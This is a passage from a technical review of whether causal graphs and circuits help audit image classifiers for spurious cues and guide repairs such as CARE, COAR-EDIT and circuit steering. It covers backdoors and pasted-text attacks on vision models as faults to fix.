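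To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, which are groups of parts from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. If adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the smallest circuit is the smallest collection that includes at least one member of every blocking set. In the worked example, if the circuit only has to preserve h's contribution, the blocking sets are {h} and {a1, a2}, so the smallest circuits are {h, a1} and {h, a2}. On MNIST, they searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons, which took thousands of proofs for each image. In some runs, this showed that the circuit from a single pass was already as small as possible.

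Each of these circuits leaves out either a1 or a2, so the blocking sets are more useful to an auditor. If wheels and graffiti are each enough for the classifier to predict "freight car", then {wheels, graffiti} is a blocking set, and the auditor can see from it that the classifier can use either.

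## Can the graphs show that a classifier relies on the wrong cues?

An auditor who learns that a classifier can use either of two units still has to find out what each unit responds to, for example that one responds to graffiti. Auditors want to know which cues the classifier uses, whether its predictions would change without those cues, and whether they can find faults that nobody suspected. Evidence on unsuspected faults is the scarcest, because researchers usually test methods on faults they already know about.

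### The wolf and the malamute

In Ahmad and colleagues' example, ResNet18 labels a white wolf a malamute, and the graph leads to one unit for the animal's head and one for its body. An auditor learns little from this, because a wolf's head and body look much like a malamute's and any map that marks the only animal in the photograph would agree. A person would look in the same places, so the example doesn't reveal a wrong cue. If snow also raised the malamute score, an explanation limited to two regions could leave it out.

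Switching off the two units and checking whether the label changes to "white wolf" would test the explanation. But even a success would cover only one case, which the researchers chose. To find out how often the graphs explain mistakes, they would need to sample misclassified photographs at random and make a prediction for each one before intervening.

### Testing whether a cue is harmful

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious cue harmful if the cue alone makes the classifier predict the class. For example, a classifier is at fault if it labels a photo of bees on a bird feeder "hummingbird". But people also use context, so a feeder may reasonably make the classifier more confident when a hummingbird is there.

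The Spurious ImageNet dataset tests this with photographs that show a cue without its object, such as graffiti without a freight car. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 classes. The AUC for a class is the chance that a random photograph of the object gets a higher probability for that class than a random photograph of the cue alone. If two freight cars score 0.9 and 0.6, and two graffiti photographs score 0.7 and 0.1, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75. A classifier that ignores graffiti should have an AUC close to 1.

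Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers gave it the wrong label the researchers were looking for, so the AUC doesn't estimate how often graffiti causes mistakes in ordinary use.

The proposed correction, SpuFix, splits a class's logit into contributions from different directions in the last hidden layer and subtracts the positive contributions of the directions that people have marked as spurious. If the freight-car logit is 12 and the graffiti direction contributes 4, the corrected logit is 8.

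### Circuits made of readable features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses these photographs to test whether a graph can lead an auditor to a harmful cue. Because many neurons are polysemantic, the researchers first trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. This is a small network that approximates a vector x as a sum of a few entries from a long dictionary:

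x ≈ b + z(1)d(1) + z(2)d(2) + …,

where b is a constant vector, each d is a dictionary entry, or feature, and all but a fixed number of the activations z are zero. The researchers labelled 6,600 features in three transformers by looking at the images and patches that activated them most. One feature responds to the foreheads of many kinds of animal. In a blind comparison, 16 people from outside the field also found the features easier to interpret than neurons at every layer.

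The residual replacement model is a graph with these features as its nodes, plus a node at each layer for whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. The method averages each feature over the image's patches and estimates the importance of an edge from feature u to feature d in the next layer as

importance = (effect of d on the score) × (effect of u on d) × (u − u′),

where u′ is the median activation of u across the dataset. The two effects are gradients. Suppose graffiti has an activation of 3 and a median of 0, each unit of it raises the freight-car feature by 0.5, and each unit of that feature raises the score by 2. The edge then has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

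To draw a circuit for one image, the method keeps the most important features in the last layer. It then works down layer by layer, keeping the features with the strongest edges to those it has already kept. This takes a few seconds. The edges only estimate the effects of interventions, as in attribution patching, and they leave out the attention heads and MLPs that carry out the computation.

The researchers checked the circuits with real ablations. For the standard ViT, the circuits retained 94.1% of the model's performance, averaged over a range of sizes. Random circuits retained 30.2%, and circuits made of neurons retained 61.4%. When they ablated a circuit's features in one layer, its features in later layers fell by 54.5% on average, against 35.6% for random circuits. So the circuits capture influence between layers, although an average over sizes doesn't show how well the smallest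 ones work.

#### Seven known cues

For the audit, the researchers kept only three features per layer, about 33 in all. They chose seven classes that Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported as having spurious cues, and took one image containing the cue for each class. They found the cue in the circuit in all seven cases.

| Class | Feature they identified | Where the cue is |
|---|---|---|
| freight car | graffiti | on the object |
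| hard disc | label | on the object |
| hummingbird | bird feeder | beside the object |
| koala | eucalyptus | around the object |
| fireboat | water jet | beside the object |
| gondola | house or river | around the object |
| racket | tennis court or player | around the object |

In the freight-car circuit, features for graffiti, containers and wheels all feed a freight-car feature in the next layer. An auditor can therefore see that the classifier combines graffiti with sensible cues like containers and wheels, which a heatmap over the side of the car would not show.

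The researchers then ablated the one spurious feature in each class and repeated Neuhaus and colleagues' test:

| Classifier | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| original ViT | 84.9% | 0.854 |
| spurious features ablated | 84.8% | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 84.8% | 0.917 |

The ablations removed about a third of the wrongly ordered pairs and achieved nearly 80% of SpuFix's improvement. This is impressive, since SpuFix uses all the training images of a class, while the circuit came from one photograph. SpuFix is only another method, so a better choice of features might beat it, even though the researchers call it an upper bound.

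The rise in AUC is good evidence that the features carry the cues. Lowering the freight-car score equally on every photograph would leave the ranking of the photographs, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. So the ablation must have lowered the scores of photographs that contain only the cues more than the scores of photographs that show a real freight car.

The accuracy figures are less reassuring, because the seven classes, which include hummingbirds and koalas, account for only 350 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A fall of 0.1 percentage points is about 50 photographs. If all of them belonged to these classes, the classifier would misclassify an additional one in seven of the classes' photographs. Accuracy for each class would show whether this happened.

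The test is also weak evidence that auditors could use the graphs to find unknown faults. The researchers knew which classes had a problem, chose an image that showed it and picked the feature by hand. They didn't draw circuits for classes without a known cue to see how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. They also didn't check whether the edges were needed. All seven ablated features are in the same layer, so a list of that layer's most influential features might have revealed the same cues.

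### Reading a graph from weights

A circuit built from one photograph can't include a cue that isn't in the photograph. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) instead build one graph for the whole model and use a rule to pick out suspicious connections.

They use a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but imitates what the MLPs do. Each of its features reads the input to one MLP and helps to reconstruct the outputs of that MLP and later ones. Every feature therefore has a reading vector and several writing vectors, which stay the same for all images. The raw weight of an edge from feature s to feature t is

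w(s,t) = (sum of the vectors that s writes between the two layers) · (the vector that t reads),

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If s writes in the direction that t reads, the weight is large.

A large raw weight can connect two features that are almost never active together, so it may have no effect on real images. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how often both features are active:

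edge = P(s and t both active) × w(s,t).

These edges combine the weights of the transcoder, which only approximates the classifier, with a count of how often features occur together, and no interventions are involved. The count depends on the image collection, so only the raw weights are independent of the input, although Chen and colleagues describe the graph that way. They acknowledge that the graph does not fully capture causal relations.

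They used interventions only to check the result. For 50 random ImageNet classes, they set the ten features that the graph ranked highest to their averages and measured accuracy:

| Model | Original | Random features | Top ten by edge | Top ten by raw weight | Top ten by co-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 22% | 48% | 50% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 62% | 67% | 72% |
| supervised ViT | 70% | 66% | 44% | 60% | 62% |

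Combining weights and co-activation identifies more important features than using either alone. However, removing whole features doesn't test the individual edges. A graffiti feature could affect the classifier's output through a different route from the one in the graph.

#### Flagging cues automatically

To find spurious cues, Chen and colleagues start from the feature with the most influence on a class's logit. They then compare the strength of its incoming edges with how often each source feature accompanies it in photographs of the class, taken from ImageNet and two other collections. The rule has three outcomes:

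- **Strong edge, rarely present:** spurious, such as graffiti for freight cars.
- **Strong edge, often present:** causal.
- **Weak edge, often present:** non-discriminative, meaning that the model sees the feature but doesn't use it to tell the class apart.

In a ViT trained on ImageNet, the rule flagged graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, which matches Neuhaus and colleagues' findings. The hummingbird result makes sense, because a feeder is clearly visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training images.

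But how often a feature appears with a class does not reliably show whether it is part of that class. In any collection, nearly every photograph of a freight car shows rails. If the classifier relied on rails, the rule would label them causal, even though an empty track is not a freight car. The rule could label a real part of the car spurious if photographs seldom show it, as with the underside. It may also miss the rare cues it is meant to find, because edge strength already includes co-activation. A cue that is active with the freight-car feature one sixteenth as often as wheels needs a raw weight 16 times as large to get an equally strong edge.

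Chen and colleagues call the discovery automatic because nobody has to name a cue in advance, but someone still has to look at the images that activate a flagged feature and decide what it represents. More importantly, the two examples were already known. They don't report how many features the rule flags across ImageNet's 1,000 classes or how many of those are harmful.

### The altered image decides what an audit can find

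A graph built by activation patching depends instead on how the photograph is altered. Żukowska and colleagues remove the object but keep the background, so Vi-CD drops any edge that carries only background cues.

Suppose the score for "husky" receives 5 points through an edge that responds to the dog and 4 through an edge that responds to snow.

| Altered photograph | Change when the dog edge is patched | Change when the snow edge is patched |
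|---|---|---|
| dog removed, snow kept | −5 | 0 |
| snow replaced with grass, dog kept | 0 | −4 |

When the dog is removed from the photograph, the method keeps only the dog edge. The finished circuit still scores 9 because the discarded snow edge adds its 4 points from the altered photograph, which still contains the snow. The circuit's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the classifier can classify accurately without the snow.

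Five of the seven cues in the earlier table lie outside the object, so Vi-CD would probably drop any edges that carry only those cues. The other two, graffiti and the hard disc's label, disappear when the object is removed, so their edges can stay in the circuit. But the auditor can't tell from this pair of images whether an edge carries graffiti or wheels. A version of the photograph with only the graffiti painted over would let the auditor tell them apart.

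Żukowska and colleagues use another kind of pair to study attacks in which someone writes a misleading word on a picture. They compare the picture with and without the word to find a circuit that describes how the model responds to text. Each pair tests for the difference the investigator put there, so this approach suits cues someone already suspects. The residual replacement model instead compares every feature with its median over many images, so it can pick up the feeder as well as the bird without anyone choosing a cue in advance.

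#### Cues that move to other parts of the image

Even with the right pair of images, an auditor can look for a cue in the wrong place. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, kept the object and removed or replaced a cue, usually the background. They then ran the original photograph and, at one layer at a time, replaced the signals at the cue's location with those from the altered photograph. Their measure is

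withdrawability = (original score − patched score) / (original score − score without the cue).

If the bird's class score is 10 with a water background and 6 without it, removing the background lowers the score by 4. If patching an early layer lowers the score to 7, it reproduces 75% of that drop. If patching a late layer lowers the score to 9.6, it reproduces only 10%, although both patches replace the same part of the image.

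Wang and Lu tested a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on two collections, one of birds on land or water backgrounds and one of cars in city or country scenes. In 86% to 93% of cases, patching the cue's location stopped working at some depth and stayed ineffective from there on. The median depth was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. By then, enough information about the cue had reached other locations to keep the prediction much the same despite the patch.

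The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", is somewhat misleading because the cue is still in the photograph that the network receives. Wang and Lu remove only its later signals at one location. They also selected cases in which removing the cue from the photograph lowered the score.

The result does weaken explanations based on where a signal appears in a late layer. A late unit that is active over the wolf's head may carry information about the snow around it. Ablating a feature at every position, as in the residual replacement model, avoids this problem if the feature still represents the cue. However, Wang and Lu's method requires a mask that marks the cue, so it can only trace a cue that someone already suspects.

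### Auditing with region maps

An auditor can also look for wrong cues without opening the network. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, compare attribution maps from three models. One is the classifier under audit, one learned the same task from balanced data, and one predicts the suspected attribute, such as the background. The method works as follows:

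1. Divide each image into a grid and rank the squares by their importance to each model.
2. Remove from the audited classifier's ranking whatever the balanced model's ranking can predict, and do the same for the attribute model.
3. Correlate what remains. A high correlation suggests that the classifier looks where the attribute is visible, beyond what the task requires.
4. Group images whose maps show similar patterns.

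The grouping is the main addition to an earlier method from *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025). That method combined the rankings of all images, which could hide a cue whose position varies between images.

The audited chest X-ray models had to detect fluid around the lungs and were suspected of relying on the patient's sex. The maps placed the task evidence on the lungs and the shortcut evidence mostly around the breast shadow or in lower areas outside the lungs. Such maps are useful when the cue has no obvious name, because statistics can show that a shortcut exists without showing what it looks like. *Representation Is Not Reliance* addresses the same difficulty with automated concept discovery.

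The maps can also help an auditor find likely mistakes. Achara and colleagues measured the classifier's error rate on each group of images in half of the test set, then used those rates to rank the images in the other half. The 20% ranked as riskiest contained well over 20% of the errors. In one group of face photographs, the classifier got the hair colour wrong for nine of the ten most typical images, and nine of the ten showed men.

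Evidence that the marked regions cause the errors is weaker. Covering the squares with the most task evidence usually hurt accuracy more than covering random squares. Covering the shortcut squares often left accuracy unchanged or improved it, but didn't consistently reduce the gap between the best and worst groups, and widened it on the bird photographs. Achara and colleagues caution that covered images are unlike normal ones, and that such tests don't show where the shortcut information travels inside the model. An accurate graph could show where it travels.

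The region method depends on prior knowledge too. Achara and colleagues planted the correlations in the training data, and the auditor needs labels for the suspected attribute and enough balanced data to train the other two models. With those labels, the auditor can already detect a problem by comparing accuracy between groups, and the maps add where in the image to look. For the ResNet on chest X-rays, the accuracy gap was 41 percentage points, compared with 12 after balanced training.

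### Finding faults that nobody suspected

The best evidence that unsuspected cues can be found comes from Neuhaus and colleagues, who used no graph. They searched for such cues in all 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small malicious changes to its input. For each class, they looked for the directions in that layer along which the training images differ most, since a cue such as a feeder appears in only some hummingbird photographs. They then generated an image for each direction, starting from plain grey, to see what that direction responds to.

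A person looked at ten directions per class, each shown with its generated image, five training photographs and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained in 233 classes. One was graffiti on freight cars, which an earlier search of ImageNet had missed. For selected features, tests on real photographs showing only the cue confirmed that several other classifiers made the same mistake.

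None of the graph methods has passed a comparable test. The residual replacement model and Chen and colleagues' rule recovered cues from this list. Wang and Lu began with a specified cue or attribute, as did Achara and colleagues. The malamute example started from an unexplained mistake, but nobody confirmed what caused it.

A fairer trial would give auditors circuits for a mixture of classes, some with a confirmed cue and some without a known one, without telling them which were which. A second group would get only training photographs and heatmaps. The researchers would record the cues each group found, its false alarms and the time it took, since a circuit with 33 features could easily take longer than 45 seconds to read. Some apparent false alarms might be cues that Neuhaus and colleagues missed, so each would need testing on photographs that show the cue without the object.

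## Can the graphs guide repair?

Once an auditor has confirmed that a classifier relies on graffiti, an engineer has to remove that reliance. The engineer could retrain the classifier on better photographs, but this takes time and computing power, and the original training data may be gone. An explanatory graph lists the units that affect the freight-car score, and the engineer may need to change only a few of them instead of retraining the whole classifier.

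A good repair reduces the fault on images the engineer did not use to design it, without changing other behaviour, including accuracy on classes and groups too small to move the overall average. The repair is evidence for the graph only if the graph's units are better targets than units picked at random or by a simpler ranking, such as gradient size. If changing any 200 filters would have worked, the repair still improves the classifier but gives no reason to trust the graph.

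In their short survey *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair*, Vares and Johnson (2025) note that causal repair has no standard benchmark, so each study uses its own faults, networks and measures.

### Masking the units that lower a class's score

Ahmad and colleagues base their repair on the units their method sets aside as noisy, which are those that raise the class score when cut. They mask a share of these units' weights in every layer while the network classifies an image, which leaves the stored weights unchanged and requires no retraining. They tested this on LeNet for all ten digits and on four ImageNet networks for ten animal classes, and report that the masks improve accuracy for some classes and correct some wrong predictions.

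Some improvement is almost guaranteed, because the method picked these weights for their ability to raise that class's score. The paper reports each mask's effect on its own class but not on the others, the same gap as in Anani and colleagues' retention test. It also doesn't compare the masks with random ones.

The effect on other classes matters because a "noisy" unit may be doing useful work. Suppose a unit responds to closed loops on the left of a digit, which are evidence for an 8 and against a 3. If L is its signal, the scores are

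"3" = 6 − 2L and "8" = 1 + 2L.

The unit is active on an untidy 3 whose ends nearly touch, and it lowers the score for "3". The method uses only images of 3s, so it treats the unit as noise and removes the unit's edge to that score.

| Digit | L | Normal scores for 3 and 8 | Scores with the mask for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear 3 | 0 | 6, 1 | 6, 1 |
| untidy 3 | 1.5 | 3, 4 | 6, 4 |
| 8 | 2 | 2, 5 | 6, 5 |

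The mask corrects the untidy 3, but the network now reads the 8 as a 3.

An engineer therefore needs a rule for when to apply each mask. The rule can't depend on the true class, since anyone who knew that wouldn't need the classifier. Using the predicted class doesn't work either, because the network classifies the untidy 3 as an 8 and would apply the mask for 8, which raises the score for "8" further. The engineer could run the image once with each mask and take the highest score, but that requires 1,000 runs for ImageNet, and each score comes from a network whose mask has removed evidence against the class being scored. Ahmad and colleagues don't propose a rule, but they could at least leave one mask on permanently and measure accuracy on all ten digits.

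### Searching for new weights

Deleting units is a crude way to change a network. *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2022) keeps all the neurons and adjusts the weights of some. Its method, CARE, ranks the neurons by their effect on a fault and then searches for better weights for the top 10%.

For images, the fault was a backdoor. An attacker adds a small mark to some training pictures and gives them all the same label, so the trained network assigns that label to any picture with the mark. The attack success rate is the share of marked pictures that get the attacker's label.

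CARE scores a neuron x by

causal attribution = E[y | do(x = β)],

where y measures the fault and β is the value at which the experimenter holds the neuron. For a backdoor, y is the network's output for the attacker's class. Unlike the average treatment effect, this formula doesn't subtract the result of a normal run, but that result is the same for every neuron, so subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking.

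The choice of β, the value at which a neuron is held, can change whether that neuron stands out. Suppose a neuron is silent on ordinary pictures, has the value 5 on marked ones, and adds twice its value to the score for the attacker's class. Holding it at 5 on ordinary pictures raises that score by 10, so the neuron stands out, but holding it at 0 changes nothing because it is already silent on them.

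#### The particle swarm

The search uses 20 "particles", each of which is a complete set of values for the chosen weights. In every round, a particle moves partly in its previous direction, partly towards the best values it has found itself, and partly towards the best that any particle has found:

velocity ← 0.8 × velocity + a × (own best − position) + b × (swarm's best − position),

position ← position + velocity,

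where a and b are random numbers between 0 and 0.41. The particles try to minimise

penalty = (1 − α) × fault rate + α × (1 − accuracy).

With α = 0.2, the value used for all three image networks, a drop of one percentage point in attack success offsets a loss of up to four percentage points in accuracy. The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if it reaches its target or makes no progress for ten rounds. Sun and colleagues write that every particle starts at the original weights with zero velocity. Under these formulas, the particles would then never move, so their program must add some initial variation.

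#### Results on three image datasets

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes. The attacker's mark was a white 4×4-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Sun and colleagues assumed the engineer doesn't know the mark's appearance or position, and used an existing technique to reconstruct an approximate mark from the network.

| Images | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
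|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 98.1% | 0% | 96.6% | 96.5% |
| MNIST | 98.7% | under 1% | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.8% | 0.07% | 91.4% | 92.0% |

Each repair took eight or nine minutes on a dual-core computer. Sun and colleagues also ran the search on neurons chosen in other ways. The next table gives the reduction in attack success for each choice.

| Images | CARE's neurons | Largest gradients | Random neurons | All weights |
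|---|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 100% | 2% | 0.5% | 39% |
| MNIST | 99% | 11% | 9% | 52% |
| Fashion-MNIST | over 99% | 70% | 9% | 17% |

This is the best evidence from these repairs that ranking units by intervention finds good targets. On tables of personal data, where the fault was unfair treatment of protected groups, the advantage was mostly a smaller loss of accuracy. Repairing neurons with large gradients improved fairness by 74% on average, compared with 62% for the neurons CARE chose, but it lowered accuracy by about 18 points, compared with less than two for CARE.

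The search over all weights is a weaker baseline than it looks. It ran for no longer than CARE's search and stopped before converging. Particle swarm optimization is also slow at adjusting so many weights at once, and ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning might do much better.

Another weakness is that CARE's search measures its penalty on the test set with the reconstructed mark added, and the final success rate comes from the same images and mark. The search tries at most about 2,000 candidates, so it is unlikely to have tailored the weights to thousands of individual images. Reusing the mark is a bigger concern, because the reconstruction is visibly imperfect and a network that ignores it may still respond to the attacker's real square.

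In these three networks, CARE changed only the dense layers at the end. Sun and colleagues left out the convolutional layers because they tend to detect local features such as edges and textures. The filters that respond to the white square are therefore still in place, but the dense layers no longer use their output. That may be enough for a repair, but it doesn't show that CARE could pick out the right filters among thousands. CARE also ranks neurons without recording the causal links between them, so its success is stronger evidence for causal rankings than for causal graphs.

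Causal methods differ less from fine-tuning and pruning than Vares and Johnson suggest. They argue that fine-tuning and pruning rely on correlations, so their fixes often don't generalise, and that causal methods avoid this. CARE uses interventions to choose which neurons to repair, but its search then keeps whatever weights do best on a set of images, much as fine-tuning does.

### Comparing the images that fail with those that don't

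Shah and colleagues choose what to remove by comparing two small sets of images. The target set shows the fault and the reference set doesn't. They compute COAR scores for every image in both sets and give each unit a t-score,

t = (mean score on target − mean score on reference) / √(variance on target / number of target images + variance on reference / number of reference images).

To raise accuracy on the target images, the method, COAR-EDIT, sets the units with the most negative t-scores to zero. Suppose a filter has a mean score of −0.3 on ten target images and 0.1 on ten reference images, with a variance of 0.04 in each set. Its t-score is −0.4 / √0.008, or about −4.5. Removing the filter should raise the margin by 0.3 on the target images and lower it by 0.1 on the reference images.

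The t-score is meant to find units that matter for the target images and not for the reference images, but using it to choose which units to remove can harm the reference images. If the variances are equal, a filter with means of −0.4 on the target images and 0 on the reference images has the same t-score as one with means of 0 and 0.4, because the difference in means is the same. Removing the first filter helps the target images, while removing the second does nothing for them and harms the reference images.

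#### What the edits achieved

Shah and colleagues tested four kinds of fault. The first was in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The second was in CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, where the classifier had to tell whether the hair is blond. For both, the researchers tracked worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handles worst. The third was a backdoor in CIFAR-10, where half of the aeroplane training pictures had a small blue square. The fourth was text pasted onto photographs, which can make CLIP name the word instead of the object.

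| Fault | Parts removed | Accuracy where the fault occurs | Other accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| waterbirds on land | 210 of 22,720 filters | 64% → 83% | overall accuracy (87%) doesn't fall |
| blond men in CelebA | 26 of 22,720 filters | 47% → 85% | overall accuracy (96%) falls by 5% |
| blue square | 25 of 2,306 filters | 37% → 84% | changes by at most 1% |
| pasted text | 300 of 82,944 weight rows | 51% → 89% | no fall on photographs without text |

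These gains are on images that the method did not use to choose the filters, which is an advantage over CARE's test. Shah and colleagues chose the weight rows for the text edit using computer-generated text, but the edit also raised accuracy on photographs of objects with real written labels, from 54% to 86%. After the backdoor edit, the correlation between pictures' margins with and without the square rose from 0.41 to 0.92, so the square had lost most of its influence on individual pictures too.

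The method needs few images. It used 10 target photographs for Waterbirds and 20 for CelebA, and an equal number of reference photographs for each. But Shah and colleagues chose how many filters to remove by checking worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set.

The CelebA edit helped blond men but made the classifier worse on the other three groups combined, a trade an engineer might accept. The average over the four groups rose from 84% to 90%, which adds 24 points in total. Blond men gained at least 38 points, so the other three groups together must have lost about 14 points or more.

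Shah and colleagues also removed a whole class from a ResNet-50. Setting eight filters to zero cut its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without hurting other classes, and the effect was similar on sketches. Correcting single mistakes worked less well as a repair. Removing three filters changed one label from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen", and the researchers could correct every misclassified validation image with a separate edit for each, at a median loss of up to 0.2% in accuracy. On 50,000 validation images, a 0.2% loss is 100 images, far more than the one corrected.

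#### The missing rival

None of these edits has a control that removes other filters. Removing 26 random filters out of 22,720 is unlikely to raise accuracy by 38 points, so a random control would probably not be very informative. A more informative comparison would use simpler scores in the same t-test, such as the effect of removing each filter on its own. COAR predicts the effect of removing 5% of the filters much better than those scores do, but the CelebA edit removes only about 0.1%. Interactions between filters may matter little when so few are removed, so the simpler scores might lead to an equally good edit.

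Without that comparison, the edits can't settle whether finding the responsible parts of a model helps people edit it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact inside a language model doesn't necessarily help anyone edit it, while Shah and colleagues regard their own results as support for the opposite view. Those results show that COAR's choices are good enough for several repairs, but they don't show that a cruder way of locating the fault would have failed.

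### Steering along the edges of a circuit

Żukowska and colleagues also tried to repair errors caused by text on photographs. They searched for circuits for 13 words that often mislead OpenCLIP, such as "orange" and "church". Theirs is the only one of these repairs that uses edges to decide where to intervene. The residual replacement model also has edges, but its repair removed whole features.

They don't cut the circuit. For each of its components they estimate a direction v that represents the text. They scale the component's signals with and without the word to length 1, subtract one from the other and average over pictures. When the model runs, they subtract part of that direction from the component's signal h:

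steered h = h − s × max(0, c) × v, with c = (h · v) / (v · v),

where s is the strength of the steering. If v = (1, 0), h = (4, 3) and s = 0.5, then c is 4 and the steered signal is (2, 3). If h were (−4, 3), c would be negative and the signal would stay the same. Steering is therefore milder than ablation, because whatever else the component contributes gets through.

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the strength that reduces attack success by about 90%. Because that reduction is a condition of the test, the finding is how much accuracy the classifier loses at that strength.

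| Text on the picture | Attack success | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| one large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

The defence lowers accuracy by little more than one point for large and small text. For text around the border (the paper's "bezel text"), the loss is 7.2 points, or about one in eight of the pictures that the model had classified correctly. The loss for border text also varies by word, from about two points for "orange" to 11 for "mask". Stopping the attack doesn't fully restore the model, as steering regains about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack with one large word and a little under half with border text.

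Steering the same number of random edges reduced accuracy by a similar amount but affected the attack much less. Strongly steering edges outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, even made the attack more successful. The circuits therefore contain better targets than random edges. Steering only the edges into the early layers reduced attack success considerably, which suggests that the model starts to process the text early.

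A second experiment shows why the random control is needed. Żukowska and colleagues used circuits for three kinds of gun to stop OpenCLIP from matching harmless pictures with captions containing added words about danger. The error rate fell from 11.7% to about 5%. With random edges it fell to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement didn't depend on the circuit. The model's ability to find the right caption stayed about the same in both cases.

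#### One circuit for each word

Each of these circuits comes from pictures with one particular word, but an attacker can write any word. To defend a model in use, an engineer would need circuits that work for words outside the sample, or would have to steer along many circuits at once and add up their side effects. Finding a circuit on pictures with the word "orange" and testing it on pictures with the word "church" would show how serious this problem is.

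Steering may also impair recognition of the class that the word names. The direction for the written word "orange" could overlap with the direction for the fruit. Any damage would show up in accuracy on photographs of oranges, but hardly in overall accuracy.

#### Whether the edges mattered

It is unclear how much of the success depends on edges. Żukowska and colleagues compute one direction for each sending component and describe the steering as a change to that component's output. If every later component receives the changed output, the circuit's edges only identify the senders, and a list of attention heads and MLPs would have worked as well.

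Shah and colleagues' text edit also suggests that such a list can be enough, since it used no edges and regained 38 of the 44 points that CLIP had lost to generated text. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Shah and colleagues used 180 photographs of household objects, while Żukowska and colleagues used a different CLIP model that had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Neither study runs both repairs on the same model and pictures or compares its repair with fine-tuning.

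### Shortcuts that many layers share

All these repairs assume that a fault is located in a particular part of the network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) tested this assumption for shortcuts, their term for rules based on spurious cues. They concluded that no single part of a network is responsible for shortcuts.

They divided each network into six blocks and trained it on two versions of the same data. The cue does not predict the class in the clean version but nearly always matches it in the skewed version. The cues were a handwritten digit blended strongly into the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, the background in Waterbirds, and the person's sex in CelebA. The networks were a ResNet-18, two other CNNs and DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer.

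They then trained hybrids, in which some blocks learned from clean images and the rest from skewed ones. Both kinds of block trained in parallel, so that each could adapt to its neighbours. If a ResNet-18 makes errors on 2.1% of clean Waterbirds test images after clean training and on 18.2% after skewed training, the shortcut costs 16.1 points. The hybrids show how those points depend on each block:

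- **Encoding** is the share of the added error that disappears when the blocks in question learn from clean images and the others from skewed ones.
- **Forgetting** is the share that remains when the blocks in question learn from skewed images and the others from clean ones.

No single block accounted for all of the encoding or forgetting. On CIFAR-10, giving clean images to just one block of the ResNet-18 removed at most 66% of the added error, and giving skewed images to just one block added at most 5% of it. In general, the earlier blocks learned to represent the cue, and the later ones stopped using the features that define the class.

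The layers that encoded the cue also varied. In DeiT-Ti, the second and third blocks accounted for 80% of the encoding of the digit in the corner, while the fifth accounted for 59% of the encoding of a person's sex. An engineer who searches only the last layers, or only the dense ones, may therefore miss some cues. Tsoy and Konstantinov recommend choosing layers separately for each dataset and type of network.

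#### Why removing a few units can still work

This finding is compatible with Shah and colleagues' success with 26 filters, despite the apparent conflict. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured which layers have to learn from skewed data for the shortcut to develop, whereas a repair only has to stop the finished network from using it. A signal that passes through every layer can still depend on a few filters at some point, and removing those filters blocks it.

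Suppose the margin for "waterbird" is

margin = S + 4B,

where S is evidence from the bird's shape and B is evidence from the background. For a waterbird on land, S is 1 and B is −1, so the margin is −3 and the classifier is wrong. Removing the filters that carry B leaves a margin of 1, which is correct, however many earlier layers helped to compute B.

If skewed training had reduced the weight on S to zero, removing B would not repair the classifier, because the margin would then be zero and the classifier could only guess. The engineer would have to increase the weight on S, which CARE's search could do but COAR-EDIT could not.

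#### The last layer as a rival

The hybrids also show how much an engineer might gain from changing only the last layer. In one of them, the final layer learned from clean images while everything before it learned from skewed ones. For the ResNet-18, starting from weights trained on ImageNet, the results were as follows:

| Images | Error after clean training | Error after skewed training | Added error removed by a clean last layer |
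|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with digits | 4.3% | 25.3% | 76% |
| Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 67% |
| CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 80% |

The share was between 67% and 88% in all four networks. The earlier layers must therefore still carry most of the information needed to recognise the class, and the main problem is that the last layer gives it too little weight. This fits the argument of *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2023).

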